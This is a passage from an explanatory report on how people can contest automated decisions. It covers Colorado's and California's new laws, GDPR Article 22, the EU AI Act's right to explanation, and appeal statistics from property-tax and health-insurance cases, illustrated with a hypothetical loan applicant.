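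Joan can appeal alone because the contract is hers and she knows about it, but other problems show up only in the results of many people. Stewart describes a case in which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission examined such results and showed that a tutoring company's hiring software rejected older applicants. The company settled for $365,000. Yurrita and colleagues' interviewees generally wanted to resolve their own cases individually, but thought a group would have a better chance of challenging the system itself. A group can also pool evidence of similar mistakes and share the cost of an expert.

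Before officials in Australia make a decision that is likely to be adverse, they are supposed to warn the person and let them respond. Calder could do the same for applicants who score between 75 and 85. It could tell Joan that her short tenure is a problem and give her a week to add anything relevant. Whether payments continue during an appeal also matters to people who already receive a benefit. Joan does not have the loan yet, so suspending the refusal would not help her, and she mainly needs a quick answer.

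Yurrita and colleagues' interviewees agreed that fixing the system's mistakes was not their job. One suggested that officials contact people before sending any warning, discuss why the system had flagged them, and stop it from flagging them again if it was wrong. However, Yurrita and colleagues note that automating first decisions may not save enough staff time to provide the reviews that people want.

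Designers could prevent some appeals by consulting the people a system will affect. An article in Pursuit (2021), a University of Melbourne magazine, describes this as part of the legal scholar Marco Almada's idea of "contestability by design". If a few newly self-employed people had tested Calder's form, they would probably have noticed that it had no box for contracts.

### Accountability for reasonableness

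None of these designs settles how Calder should choose its threshold when reasonable people disagree about it. The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin studied a similar problem in health care, where no system can pay for every useful treatment and people disagree about which ones to refuse. They concluded that a fair process could make a refusal acceptable even to someone who would have chosen differently. They called their account of that process "accountability for reasonableness."

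Wong, in *Democratizing Algorithmic Fairness*, applies it to algorithms, on the grounds that fairness measures conflict and that each one favours some people's interests over others'. The process has four conditions:

- **Publicity:** decision-makers publish their choices and the reasons for them.
- **Relevance:** the reasons are ones that fair-minded people would accept as relevant, which decision-makers can test by involving a broad range of those affected.
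- **Revision and appeals:** people can challenge the choices, and decision-makers can revise them in the light of new evidence or arguments.
- **Enforcement:** public regulation ensures that the other conditions hold.

Wong extends the publicity condition by requiring companies to explain in plain language whom an algorithm will help and whom it will harm. Wong considers a company's use of an algorithm illegitimate if it cannot give this explanation, which would make prospective value transparency a precondition for using one.

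The relevance condition is the hardest to apply. Calder justifies its threshold by saying that a lower one would lose money. Shareholders would call that reason relevant, and Joan might agree but deny that it is enough. Critics complain that Daniels and Sabin never properly define "fair-minded". Wong discusses a replacement by the philosopher Gabriele Badano, under which decision-makers look for reasons that every reasonable person could accept. In practice, this means favouring the option that is most acceptable to the people who like it least. That gives more weight to applicants who lose out under the rule, but Wong concedes that it does not settle disputes between competing claims. *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* (Binns, 2017) draws on the related democratic ideal that those with power should justify their decisions by principles that people with different outlooks can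 share.

Because the framework requires both publicity and appeals, it implies that neither is enough alone. Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues (2025) make a similar point in *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable*, where they argue that explanations are passive information unless people can act on them. However, only some appeals depend on published reasons. Joan could get a stranger's missed payments removed from her file without knowing why Calder chose any of its rules. To show that the software used the wrong threshold, she would need to know the right one, but not the reason for it. She would need published reasons to argue that Calder ignored a relevant circumstance or that its rule is unjustifiable, because she would have to address the rule's purpose.

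Publicity can also have an effect without a formal appeal. In 2020, the British exam regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to set students' grades after the pandemic prevented exams. Pursuit reports that a key criticism was the lack of any process for students to appeal, yet protests led the authorities to replace the algorithm's grades with teachers' assessments. Students across the country had received their results at the same time and could protest together. Calder's rejected applicants don't know each other, so a formal appeal matters more to them.

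Appeals can also help outsiders judge whether published reasons are honest. If Calder's officers kept refusing applicants who proved they had secure work and no other debts, anyone who saw those decisions would have reason to doubt a spokesperson's claim that the threshold protects customers from ruinous debt. Applicants can't usually see each other's appeals, so Calder would have to publish anonymised summaries of the results.

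A company that dislikes what those summaries reveal could stop publishing them, so the framework includes enforcement. Wong notes that private companies answer directly to their shareholders and only indirectly to the people their decisions affect. A regulator could require Calder to keep publishing its reasons and hearing appeals, even when this embarrasses its managers or costs them money.

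## Legal rights to reasons, correction and human review

Calder can withdraw an appeal process it set up voluntarily, so Joan would be better off with a legal right to appeal. Colorado has passed two laws on automated decisions since 2024. The first was mainly about preventing discrimination, while the second, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, mainly covers what a deployer owes someone it has refused.

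### From preventing discrimination to answering individuals

Senate Bill 24-205, which Colorado's legislature passed in 2024, would have required deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Deployers would also have had to assess the impact of their systems and run a risk management programme. A refused applicant could have appealed, with human review where technically feasible.

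No deployer ever had to comply with the Act. Lawmakers delayed it until June 2026, according to Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 26-189* (2026), a budget analysis. In April 2026, a federal court temporarily barred the state's attorney general from enforcing it, in a lawsuit brought by xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot.

A month later Colorado replaced the Act with *Senate Bill 26-189*. According to *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act*, a summary by the law firm Davis Polk, lawmakers dropped the impact assessments, the risk-management programmes and the duty of reasonable care. Discrimination is still illegal under other state laws, but the new law doesn't require deployers to look for it. This is a loss, because people who appeal individually cannot see a pattern of discrimination across a group.

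The new law covers decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and public benefits. It applies if a system's output is more than a trivial factor in the decision and affects the result, even if a person makes the final decision. One of its many exceptions is for fraud-prevention technology, so a benefits agency might argue that the law does not cover a model that selects claimants for investigation.

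### What Joan would receive

Suppose Calder operates in Colorado and refuses Joan in January 2027. It must already have told applicants that it uses an automated system, which it can do with a prominent notice on its website. Within thirty days of the refusal, it must send her a plain-language description of the decision and the system's part in it. It must also tell her how to find out which system it used, who developed it, what types of personal data the system used, and where the data came from. The same message must explain how she can correct her data and ask for human review.

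The law leaves many details to Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser. His department published the first draft of its *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (Colorado Department of Law, 2026) in August 2026 and revised it in October. Weiser adopted the final rules on 19 November, according to *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026). The final wording may differ from the August draft, but the draft shows how officials first thought the law should work.

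The law requires a description of the decision but doesn't mention reasons, while the August draft requires the principal reasons. Under the draft, a deployer could not just cite its internal policies, but "credit score and length of employment" would be specific enough. Federal credit law already requires lenders to give reasons, and Calder could use the notice it gives under that law if it added the information about the system and Joan's rights.

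Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student who commented on the October draft, objects that naming a category of data does not tell people what to challenge. Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a summary of the comment, gives the example of a job applicant whose record showed four months of relevant experience when the employer wanted twelve. She could check the record, ask whether the employer applied its criterion properly, or dispute what it inferred if she knew these figures, but not if she were told only that the employer considered "employment information".

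Thornhill also distinguishes the factors behind a score from the institution's reasons for acting on it. Joan's short tenure helps explain why she scored 81, but not why Calder refuses people who score 81. To explain that, Calder would have to discuss its threshold.

Under the August draft, Joan could request all the personal data that Calder used about her, including her score, but nothing in that part of the draft clearly entitles her to the threshold. Commenting on the October draft for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, Crenshaw (2026) argued that deployers should disclose the data behind a score but not the score itself, because people could use scores to reverse-engineer a model. That is a reasonable worry about someone who collects thousands of scores, but Joan would learn very little about Calder's model from one.

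She could also have factual mistakes corrected. If Calder had gotten a fact from someone else and had no documents to support it, the draft would require Calder to accept her word that it was wrong. Calder would then have to make the decision again with the corrected data.

However, the law does not require deployers to correct "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". This limit matters little to an applicant with wrong data in her file, but Joan's data are accurate, so she has to rely on human review.

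### What counts as meaningful human review

The law treats human review as meaningful only if the reviewer has the authority to approve, modify or override the decision and is trained to conduct the review. She must consider available, relevant primary evidence and not default to the system's output. She also needs enough information to understand the output's purpose and limitations, the kinds of data behind it and the main factors that produced it.

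An officer who only confirmed that Calder's software had run properly would not meet this definition. But the law doesn't specify what should persuade a reviewer to change a decision. Calder could give its officer the power to override refusals and also instruct her to treat a score below 85 as a good reason to refuse. She might read Joan's contract, believe it, and still think she had to turn Joan down.

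The August draft addresses some of the pressures on the reviewer. Where feasible, she must be someone who neither made the original decision nor works under the person who did. Senior managers must not steer her, and the deployer must protect her from retaliation. She may not use an automated system to help with the review. Calder would have 45 days to reply, and its reasons would have to respond to Joan's evidence instead of repeating how the model works in general.

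Under the draft, reviewers should also choose the kind of review that could change the outcome. If the system seems to have malfunctioned, the deployer may need to repair it and run it again. If the system lacked important information or the applicant's situation is unusual, the reviewer will probably need to look at evidence from the applicant.

Two of the draft's examples could lead to opposite results for Joan. In one, a property company uses software to predict whether tenants will pay their rent, and declines to renew a tenant's lease. The tenant discovers that the software counted lease violations that an investigation had cleared her of. The software has no information about the investigation, so running it again would not help, and the reviewer has to consider the tenant's evidence.

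In the other example, a shop refuses a customer a store credit card. The reviewer checks that the software worked, sees that the customer's credit score was below the threshold, and confirms the refusal. According to the draft, she doesn't have to look at the underlying evidence. This is hard to reconcile with the law's definition, unless one assumes the customer offered no evidence and the shop had none worth considering.

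If Joan sends her contract and explains that the form had no box for it, she is in much the same position as the tenant. If she writes only that the decision seems wrong, Calder could treat her like the shop's customer. She may therefore need to know what the model left out before she asks for a review, but neither the law nor the August draft clearly requires Calder to tell her.

The Chamber thought the October draft demanded too much of reviewers. Crenshaw wrote that the law requires only a trained person with the authority to override the decision. This summary omits the definition's requirements that the reviewer consider primary evidence and not default to the system's output. Without those requirements, a trained officer could uphold every refusal in seconds.

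### When a review is commercially reasonable

A deployer must offer a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a phrase the law does not define. Calder might argue that a review is reasonable only if it pays for itself. It could then refuse reviews whenever it expected fewer than one appeal in five to succeed, the break-even rate in the earlier example.

That argument would probably fail under the August draft, which lists seven factors to weigh together, including the harm to the applicant, whether it is reversible, how useful the evidence would be, the cost of the review and the size of the deployer. The deployer must prove with specific evidence that a review would be unreasonable. The draft presumes that a review is reasonable if the decision severely and irreversibly denies someone a basic human need, and it treats the tenant's loss of her home as such a case.

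Joan's loan probably would not qualify for the presumption. The draft assigns no weights to the factors, so two lenders could disagree about whether the same appeal deserved a review. The state could help by publishing some of the cases in which it accepted or rejected a lender's refusal to hold a review.

### Secrecy and enforcement

Deployers can also withhold trade secrets if they tell the applicant they are doing so. The Houston teachers could not check their scores because a supplier kept its software secret, and Colorado's law does not rule out a similar problem. The law entitles the reviewer to enough information to understand the main factors behind a score, but not to the source code. Joan might therefore have to trust the officer's account of a calculation she could not check herself.

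If Calder ignores Joan's request for a review, she cannot sue under this law, because only the attorney general can enforce it. Before acting, he must usually give a deployer sixty days to fix a violation he thinks can be fixed. This requirement ends in 2030 and does not apply to knowing or repeat offenders. Penalties can reach $20,000 per violation. A penalty would not give Joan a loan, but she could still sue under another law, for example if she had evidence of discrimination.

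The state plans to spend little on enforcement. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190, based on 0.4 of a full-time post for one year. According to the budget analysis, the extra work comes from writing the rules, and complaints under the new law should add only minimally to the department's workload. New York's experience with Local Law 144 suggests that a low number of complaints may be due more to a lack of awareness than to good behaviour.

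Enforcement may also start late. According to the budget analysis, the April court order covers later legislation that amends the 2024 Act. *AI Regulatory Roundup* (2026) reports that xAI will ask for an injunction 28 days after the attorney general finishes his rules, and that the pause will last until 14 days after the court rules on that request. If he finished on 19 November, the request would be due on 17 December. Even a ruling that same day would extend the pause to 31 December, and courts usually take longer to rule.

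Businesses wanted more time regardless of the lawsuit. Weiser's department had said it would at first concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations." Crenshaw replied that such a statement does not bind the department, and asked for at least twelve months between publication of the final rules and the start of the duties. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports similar complaints from technology and banking groups.

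Consumer groups were more worried about loopholes. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) called the proposed rules a positive step, but its lawyer told the October hearing that many of them would let deployers keep avoiding responsibility for harm. Earlier in the year, EPIC and two other groups had asked the department to require risk assessments before deployment. That would have restored part of what the legislature had just repealed, and businesses would very likely have argued that the department lacked the authority.

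### Whether developers have to disclose their values

The law requires a company that sells a system for these decisions to give its customers documentation of the intended uses, known harmful uses, categories of training data and known limitations. The company must also explain how to monitor the system and conduct human reviews. The August draft adds that the documents should give deployers a meaningful understanding of the risks and of when they should not use the system.

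The entry on limitations could reveal who is likely to lose out. For example, a vendor might write, "The model underestimates repayment by people who have recently become self-employed." That would be useful prospective value transparency, but the vendor gives the document to the lender, and the law does not require the lender to pass that sentence on to applicants.

The required documents don't have to include the rest of Calder's record for its car-loan system: the relative weight given to different errors, the fairness measure, the rejected alternatives and the reason for choosing a target. A vendor might not know the threshold, because the lender often sets it.

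If Calder built its model in-house, it would not have to produce even these documents. The law does not count a company as a developer if it builds a system for internal purposes and doesn't make it available to others. Calder would have to keep records showing that it had complied with the law, but those records would not have to include its reasons for choosing 85 per cent.

### California's choice between opting out and appealing

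California's rules take effect on the same day as Colorado's law. They cover decisions about housing, jobs, education, health care and lending, but not insurance or public benefits. They apply only to businesses that meet certain tests, such as a threshold of about $28 million in annual revenue. The privacy statute behind the rules exempts personal data that lenders handle under federal financial privacy law, so many loan applications probably fall outside them. A large landlord that scores prospective tenants is therefore a better example of a covered business than Calder.

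The landlord would first ask whether an employee is already involved, because California's rules apply only when a system substantially replaces human decision-making (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). They do not apply if an employee knows how to interpret the score, analyses it with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The landlord could avoid the rules by giving one employee the time and authority to do this properly. Tenants might benefit from that, but the rules would give them no right to appeal against the employee's decision.

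In Colorado, the law would still apply to the landlord if the score affected the result, even with the same employee involved. Staney, who writes about hiring, quotes a passage from the adopted rules that presumes a score materially influenced a decision if the deployer reviewed it before or during that decision. An employer can rebut this presumption with evidence of what else the recruiter considered, how much time she had and whether she could disagree.

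Crenshaw objected that an October version of the presumption would cover a trained reviewer who independently agreed with the software. This is true, but a deployer that cannot rebut the presumption mainly has to give notice, explain its refusals and offer reviews. These burdens seem modest compared with the risk that companies will describe every automated refusal as a human decision.

California's rules require the businesses they cover to let people either opt out of an automated decision or appeal it to a person who can overturn it. Suppose 1,000 people apply to a landlord, which refuses 300. All 1,000 could use an opt-out, but only the 300 could appeal. If a tenth of those eligible used their right, the landlord would have to process 100 applications by another method or hear 30 appeals. Many businesses will probably choose appeals for this reason.

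Most applicants might prefer the appeal to opting out too, because they would have to opt out before knowing the result, when someone with a mistake in her file has no particular reason to. But an appeal doesn't help a person who objects to the landlord scoring her at all.

Employers and schools do not have to offer either option if they use a system only to assess how well someone would perform and the system works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. This exemption at least gives employers a reason to check whether their hiring software works, which New York's bias audits do not.

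People in California can also ask a business for the system's purpose, its output about them, the parameters behind that output and an explanation of how the business used the output. That explanation might reveal a threshold, but it would not necessarily include the reason for choosing that threshold.

### Article 22 and its British replacement

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by legislation or based on the person's explicit consent. A deployer that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

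Other articles entitle a European Joan to meaningful information about the system's logic and to correction of inaccurate data. She can complain to a regulator or go to court herself. None of these rights determines how much weight the reviewer must give her evidence, so she could get a hearing and still face an officer who treats the threshold as final.

Companies have an incentive to argue that their decisions are not *solely* automated. The EU's Court of Justice has limited that argument for some credit scores, and Uber drivers challenged it in the Netherlands. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts after its software linked them to suspected fraud, but maintained that its employees had made the decisions. An Amsterdam court accepted Uber's argument in 2021. The Amsterdam court of appeal reversed that ruling in April 2023 because Uber had not shown that its employees' involvement was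 more than symbolic.

Uber therefore needed evidence of what its employees had contributed. Colorado's August draft would create similar evidence for appeals by requiring deployers to record who conducted each review, her training and authority, what material she had, when she did the work and why she reached her decision. The times could be especially revealing, because an officer could not read a contract, phone the client and write down her reasons in forty seconds.

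Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU but has since replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, in force since February 2026. Under these articles, a decision is solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved in it. Anyone judging this must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement.

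British organisations no longer need one of the three exceptions for most automated decisions, so fewer have to justify automating a decision before they start. Tighter restrictions remain for sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. Organisations must tell people about significant automated decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Someone in Joan's position would notice little difference, because lenders could often rely on the contract exception anyway.

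### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some AI-assisted decisions, even when a person made the final decision. It covers decisions that rely on many of the systems the Act classifies as high-risk, including ones for credit scoring, hiring and public benefits. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone, and she believes it harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights, she is entitled to a clear and meaningful explanation from the deployer of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article does not give her a right to appeal, so any such right would have to come from another law.

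Under the Act as passed, Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. But in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, so delaying the rules that define them could make the right hard to use in the meantime.

Under Article 27, public bodies, lenders and some insurers must also assess certain high-risk systems before using them. They must identify the kinds of people a system is likely to affect and how it might harm them. Of the requirements in these laws, this is the closest to the "expected losers" line in Calder's record. The article requires deployers to report the results to a regulator, but not to applicants.

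None of these laws would make Calder tell Joan that it gave no weight to her loss when it set the threshold.

| Law | Group-level report | Value choices disclosed to those affected | Individual reasons | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | No | No | Yes; the law requires a description of the decision, and the August draft adds the principal reasons | Yes, where commercially reasonable |
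| California's rules | No | No | Yes, on request | Yes, unless the business offers an opt-out or an exception applies |
| GDPR, Article 22 and related rights | No | No | Yes, as information about the system's logic | Yes, for solely automated decisions under the contract or consent exception |
| UK, Articles 22A to 22D | No | No | Yes, as information about the decision | Yes, for significant decisions without meaningful human involvement |
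| EU AI Act, Article 86 | No | No; under Article 27, some deployers report expected harms to a regulator | Yes, on request | No |
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Yes, for some hiring and promotion tools | No | No | No |

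## Who appeals, what appeals correct, and what people want from them

A right to appeal corrects mistakes only for people who use it. Marlow, the lender with equal error rates, wrongly refuses 80 of the 800 reliable payers in group A and 60 of the 600 in group B, or 10 per cent of each. Suppose it starts offering appeals. In group A, 30 per cent of the people wrongly refused appeal, but only 10 per cent do in group B, and half of the appeals in each group succeed.

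In group A, 24 people appeal and 12 get their loans. That leaves 68 wrongful refusals, or 8.5 per cent of the group's reliable payers. In group B, six people appeal and three get their loans, which leaves 57 wrongful refusals, or 9.5 per cent. Appeals help both groups but create a gap that was not there in the model's first decisions. Marlow would miss this gap if its fairness report counted only those first decisions.

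If *w* is the wrongful refusal rate before appeals, *a* is the share of wrongly refused people who appeal, and *s* is the share of their appeals that succeed, then:

wrongful refusal rate after appeals = *w*(1 − *as*)

When two groups start with the same *w*, they end up equal only if *a* × *s* is the same for both. For group A, this product is 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.15. Even if every appeal from group B succeeded, its product would be only 0.10, so Marlow could not close the gap unless more people in group B appealed.

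The gap is a poor reason for Marlow to abolish appeals, because that would take loans away from 15 reliable payers without helping anyone in group B. But in some systems, one person's successful appeal costs other people money.

### Property tax appeals

American counties tax homes in proportion to their estimated market value. Most homes don't sell in a given year, so assessors build computer models to estimate home values. The models often lack important facts, such as a home's condition, much as Calder's model lacked Joan's contract. Owners who think the estimate is too high can appeal.

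The Cook County Treasurer's *A Broken Property Tax Appeals System* (2025) analyses more than two million appeals by home and business owners in and around Chicago for tax years 2021 to 2023. Owners could appeal to the assessor, an independent Board of Review, or both. Filing with the Board is free and its staff offer help, but homeowners in poor neighbourhoods still appealed much less often. The table's fourth column is the product of the second and third.

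| Neighbourhood's median household income | Home assessments appealed | Appeals that won a reduction | All home assessments reduced on appeal | Rise in home tax bills due to appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $50,000 | 11% | 38% | 4% | 9.8% |
| $50,000 to $74,999 | 19% | 36% | 7% | 8.0% |
| $75,000 to $99,999 | 25% | 38% | 10% | 7.5% |
| $100,000 to $149,999 | 35% | 40% | 14% | 6.4% |
| $150,000 or more | 46% | 44% | 20% | 5.2% |

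Owners in the richest neighbourhoods won reductions nearly five times as often as those in the poorest. As at Marlow, most of the difference came from how often owners appealed. Owners in the richest neighbourhoods appealed more than four times as often, but their appeals were only slightly more likely to succeed.

Appeal rates showed similar differences by race. Homeowners appealed 35.5 per cent of assessments in majority-White neighbourhoods, 14.1 per cent in majority-Latino ones and 10.9 per cent in majority-Black ones. Large racial gaps remained between neighbourhoods with similar incomes.

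A low appeal rate would not matter much if the people who did not appeal had accurate assessments. The Cook County Treasurer notes that many owners in poorer parts of Chicago had their initial assessments lowered in 2021, which probably reduced their appeals. But a University of Chicago research centre found that, as of 2023, the county still assessed cheaper homes at a higher percentage of their market value than expensive ones, although the gap had shrunk considerably. Owners of cheaper homes therefore had at least as much reason to appeal as anyone else.

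Appeals in Cook County also raise other people's taxes, because schools and other local services mostly collect a fixed total. Suppose ten identical houses, each worth $300,000, share a tax bill of $50,000. The assessor's model overvalues each house at $330,000, but every owner still pays a fair share of $5,000. If four owners appeal and have their values corrected to $300,000, they each pay about $4,717, and the other six each pay about $5,189. The appeals correct real mistakes, but they make the distribution of the tax unfair when it was fair before.

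The rise in tax bills in the table's last column is due partly to unequal filing by homeowners and partly to appeals by businesses. Businesses won about 90 per cent of the total reduction in assessed value, which shifted $1.9 billion in taxes to homeowners over the three years. Poorer neighbourhoods tend to contain more business property, so these reductions affected them more. Even among homeowners who never appealed, bills rose by 11.1 per cent in the poorest neighbourhoods and 7.3 per cent in the richest.

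A successful appeal also doesn't prove that the original value was wrong. An independent review that the county commissioned in 2024 found that neither the assessor's appeals nor the Board's made business assessments more uniform. In the southern suburbs, the assessor had valued businesses about correctly, and the Board then lowered the values too far. In Chicago, the assessor had valued businesses too high overall, and the Board brought them down to about the right level. Appeals can add or remove errors, depending on how good the reviewers are.

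### What a high reversal rate means

American health insurers often require doctors to get approval before providing a treatment, and some use artificial intelligence to review the requests. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, covers the private plans that many older Americans choose instead of the government's traditional Medicare insurance. These plans denied 4.1 million requests in full or in part in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 per cent of the denials, and the insurers at least partly reversed 80.7 per cent of those appealed.

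It would be easy to conclude that about four denials in five are wrong. But people choose whether to appeal, and those who do may have unusually strong cases. Let *a* be the share of denials that people appeal, *r* the share of those that reviewers reverse, and *u* the share of the other denials that reviewers would have reversed if someone had appealed. Then:

share of all denials that reviewers would reverse = *ar* + (1 − *a*)*u*

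The first part, *ar*, is 0.115 × 0.807, or about 9 per cent. The total would also be 9 per cent if nobody else had a good case, 36 per cent if 30 per cent of the people who didn't appeal had one, and 81 per cent if their cases were as good as those of the people who did. The published figures are compatible with all three totals because they do not include *u*.

A doctor who realises she left out a test result has a good reason to appeal, so *u* is probably lower than *r*. Figures from traditional Medicare for 2022 fit this idea. People appealed 1.5 per cent of denials for medical equipment and won 63.9 per cent of those appeals, while they appealed 19.6 per cent of denials for ambulance transport and won 26.3 per cent. However, these are very different services, and some patients with strong cases may be too ill to appeal or may not know they can.

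Reversals can also happen for several reasons. KFF points out that the original request may have lacked a required document. In that case the insurer may have decided correctly on the information it had, though the patient still had to wait. In 2024, Kaiser reversed 51.0 per cent of the denials that people appealed and Centene reversed 95.5 per cent. Centene may have made more bad initial decisions, received stronger appeals or had more lenient reviewers.

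### Reviews that start automatically

Medicare Advantage plans, which are privately run, must send a case to an independent reviewer if they uphold their own denial on appeal, even if the patient does not ask. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) compares large insurers in this market with those in two markets without this automatic review. In 2025, insurers reversed 67 per cent of appealed denials of non-urgent requests in Medicare Advantage, compared with 47 per cent in Medicaid managed care, which serves people on low incomes, and 43 per cent in the federal marketplace for individual insurance.

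The federal health department's inspector general has suggested that automatic review may encourage plans to check their denials more carefully. That is plausible, because a plan may prefer to correct its own mistake before an outsider does. But the three markets differ in their patients and services, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gap is due to automatic review. The 67 per cent figure and the 80.7 per cent figure for 2024 come from different sets of data, so the difference between them is not evidence of a decline.

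This step begins only after someone has appealed once, so it doesn't help patients who never appeal. Marlow could go further and review all 500 of its refusals. If reviewers reversed half of the wrongful refusals, the wrongful refusal rate would fall to 5 per cent in both groups. At $40 a review, this would cost $20,000, or about $286 for each of the 70 corrections, excluding the cost of any loans reviewers approved by mistake.

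However, a reviewer who works only from the file would notice an outdated threshold but not a work contract like Joan's. Marlow could ask every refused applicant for more evidence, but the results would again depend on who replied.

### Help with filing

Many people who want to appeal never do. Holz, Novgorodsky and Simon (2024), in *Racial Inequality in Property Tax Appeals*, tested whether help would change this in Indianapolis, where the county values homes with a proprietary formula. They mailed homeowners 80,000 invitations a year in 2022 and 2023, and 1,844 people took part in an online survey. In the control group, which got no help, 36 per cent said they would like to appeal, but only 7 per cent filed.

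The researchers randomly assigned the others to three kinds of help. One group learned that 73 per cent of appeals succeeded and that a successful appeal cut the tax bill by 22 per cent on average. A second group also got step-by-step instructions and a completed form. The third group got all of this and, if they filed, a one-in-four chance of winning a guarantee of at least $75 in tax savings, with the researchers paying the difference if the county cut a winner's taxes by less.

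Instructions and a completed form raised filing by 29 percentage points among Black and Hispanic homeowners and by 34 points among the rest. The guarantee added another 14 points among Black and Hispanic homeowners but nothing among the others. Holz and colleagues take this as a sign that many Black and Hispanic homeowners expected discrimination, since the guarantee would pay out even if the county rejected their appeal. They also tested home values, education, earlier knowledge of appeals and attitudes to risk as alternative explanations, and found no evidence for any of them.

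Although the help increased filing, by March 2023 it had increased successful appeals among 2022 participants only for homeowners who were not Black or Hispanic. The county had finished only about a third of the appeals by then, so this result is based on few cases and could have changed later.

Holz and colleagues still suspect discrimination, partly because both groups chose similar evidence. In a separate experiment, they posed as homeowners and emailed assessors in several states for advice on appealing. Assessors were less likely to answer when the sender's name suggested they belonged to a minority. This is stronger evidence of unequal treatment than the early appeal results, though answering an email differs from deciding an appeal.

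The same problem could arise at Marlow. Suppose help with filing raises the appeal rate among wrongly refused people to 40 per cent in both groups, but half of the appeals succeed in group A and only a quarter in group B. The wrongful refusal rates would then be 8 and 9 per cent. The gap would still be one point, even though both groups now appealed equally often. A lender that offers help therefore has to track the results of appeals in each group as well as the number filed.

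Someone can also file an appeal on behalf of many people. The Cook County Treasurer reports that condominium associations often appeal for every owner in a building. Armour Square and Oakland, two small low-income areas of Chicago where condominium appeals did well, had high appeal rates and smaller tax increases than most of the city. Group appeals work best when one mistake affects everyone in the same way. A condominium association could show that a model had misjudged a whole building, but someone appealing for 200 loan applicants could not easily collect a different work contract from each of them.

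### Sampling decisions that nobody appealed

To estimate *u*, a deployer could ask reviewers to reconsider a small random sample of the refusals that nobody appealed. Patients did not appeal about 3.6 million of the Medicare Advantage denials in 2024. Suppose independent reviewers examined 1,000 of these and would have reversed 300. The deployer could then estimate that reviewers would reverse about 1.1 million of the 3.6 million, with a margin of error of roughly 100,000. The insurers reversed about 380,000 denials on appeal.

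The reviewers would have to ask for missing documents, as an appellant's doctor would, or they would miss the cases in which care was denied because the file was incomplete. They should also treat the sampled cases as real appeals and approve the treatment where they find a mistake, because it would be hard to justify leaving a denial in place after finding that the patient needed care.

A lender could use the same method to compare groups, but its reviewers could judge only whether an applicant seemed likely to repay. To find out who would actually repay, the lender would have to approve a random sample of the applicants it had refused. It would lose money on some of those loans, and some borrowers would end up with debts they could not pay.

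The appeal figures that insurers now publish are incomplete. KFF found that insurers must report the percentage of requests they approved after appeal, but not the number of appeals. An insurer that reports 0 per cent does not have to say whether it rejected every appeal or received none.

### What job seekers chose

People might value appeals because they correct mistakes, or because being able to answer back is a sign of respect. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) tried to separate these motives. They showed each of 1,919 American job seekers eight pairs of imaginary hiring systems and asked which system in each pair they would rather have evaluate them.

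The descriptions covered six features. A system might wrongly reject 10, 20 or 30 per cent of qualified applicants. The AI might decide alone, screen applicants before a person decided among those who passed, or make suggestions to a person who decided. The other four features were whether the system offered an explanation, a human evaluation from the start, a human review after rejection, and an independent bias audit. A computer set every feature at random, so the researchers could estimate each one's average effect on people's choices.

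| Change to the system | Increase in the chance that people chose it |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a person decides, instead of AI deciding alone | 28.7 points |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30 to 10 per cent | 28.5 points |
| AI screens and a person then decides, instead of AI deciding alone | 25.7 points |
| Appeal to a person after rejection | 15.6 points |
| Option of a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 points |
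| Meaningful explanation | 12.8 points |
| Independent bias audit | 6.8 points |

People picked one system from each pair, so the 15.6-point gap means they chose systems with an appeal about 58 per cent of the time and systems without one about 42 per cent.

If people wanted appeals only to correct mistakes, we would expect them to have cared more about appeals when the system made more mistakes. Suppose every wrongly rejected applicant appeals and half of these appeals succeed. Appeals would then reverse the rejections of 5 in every 100 qualified applicants if the system wrongly rejected 10 per cent of them, and 15 in every 100 if it wrongly rejected 30 per cent.

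But the value people placed on appeals hardly changed. A small study can miss a real change, so before looking at the data Wang and colleagues decided to treat a change of up to 5 points as negligible. The estimated changes for the appeal, the option of a human evaluation and the bias audit were all reliably within that limit. The appeal would also have met a stricter limit of 3 points.

Another result suggests that people were not mainly thinking about how to catch errors. They slightly preferred having a person decide with the AI's suggestions to having a person choose among the applicants the AI had passed. Only in the first arrangement would the person see the applications the AI wanted to reject, so it should have become more attractive as wrongful rejections increased, but it did not.

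This fits the idea that people value being able to appeal for its own sake, but there are other explanations. People may have assumed that a company with a bad system would also handle appeals badly. They may have thought that a company willing to offer appeals must have a better system than the stated error rate suggested. Or they may not have worked out how the two features would combine, which is hard to do while comparing two lists of six features.

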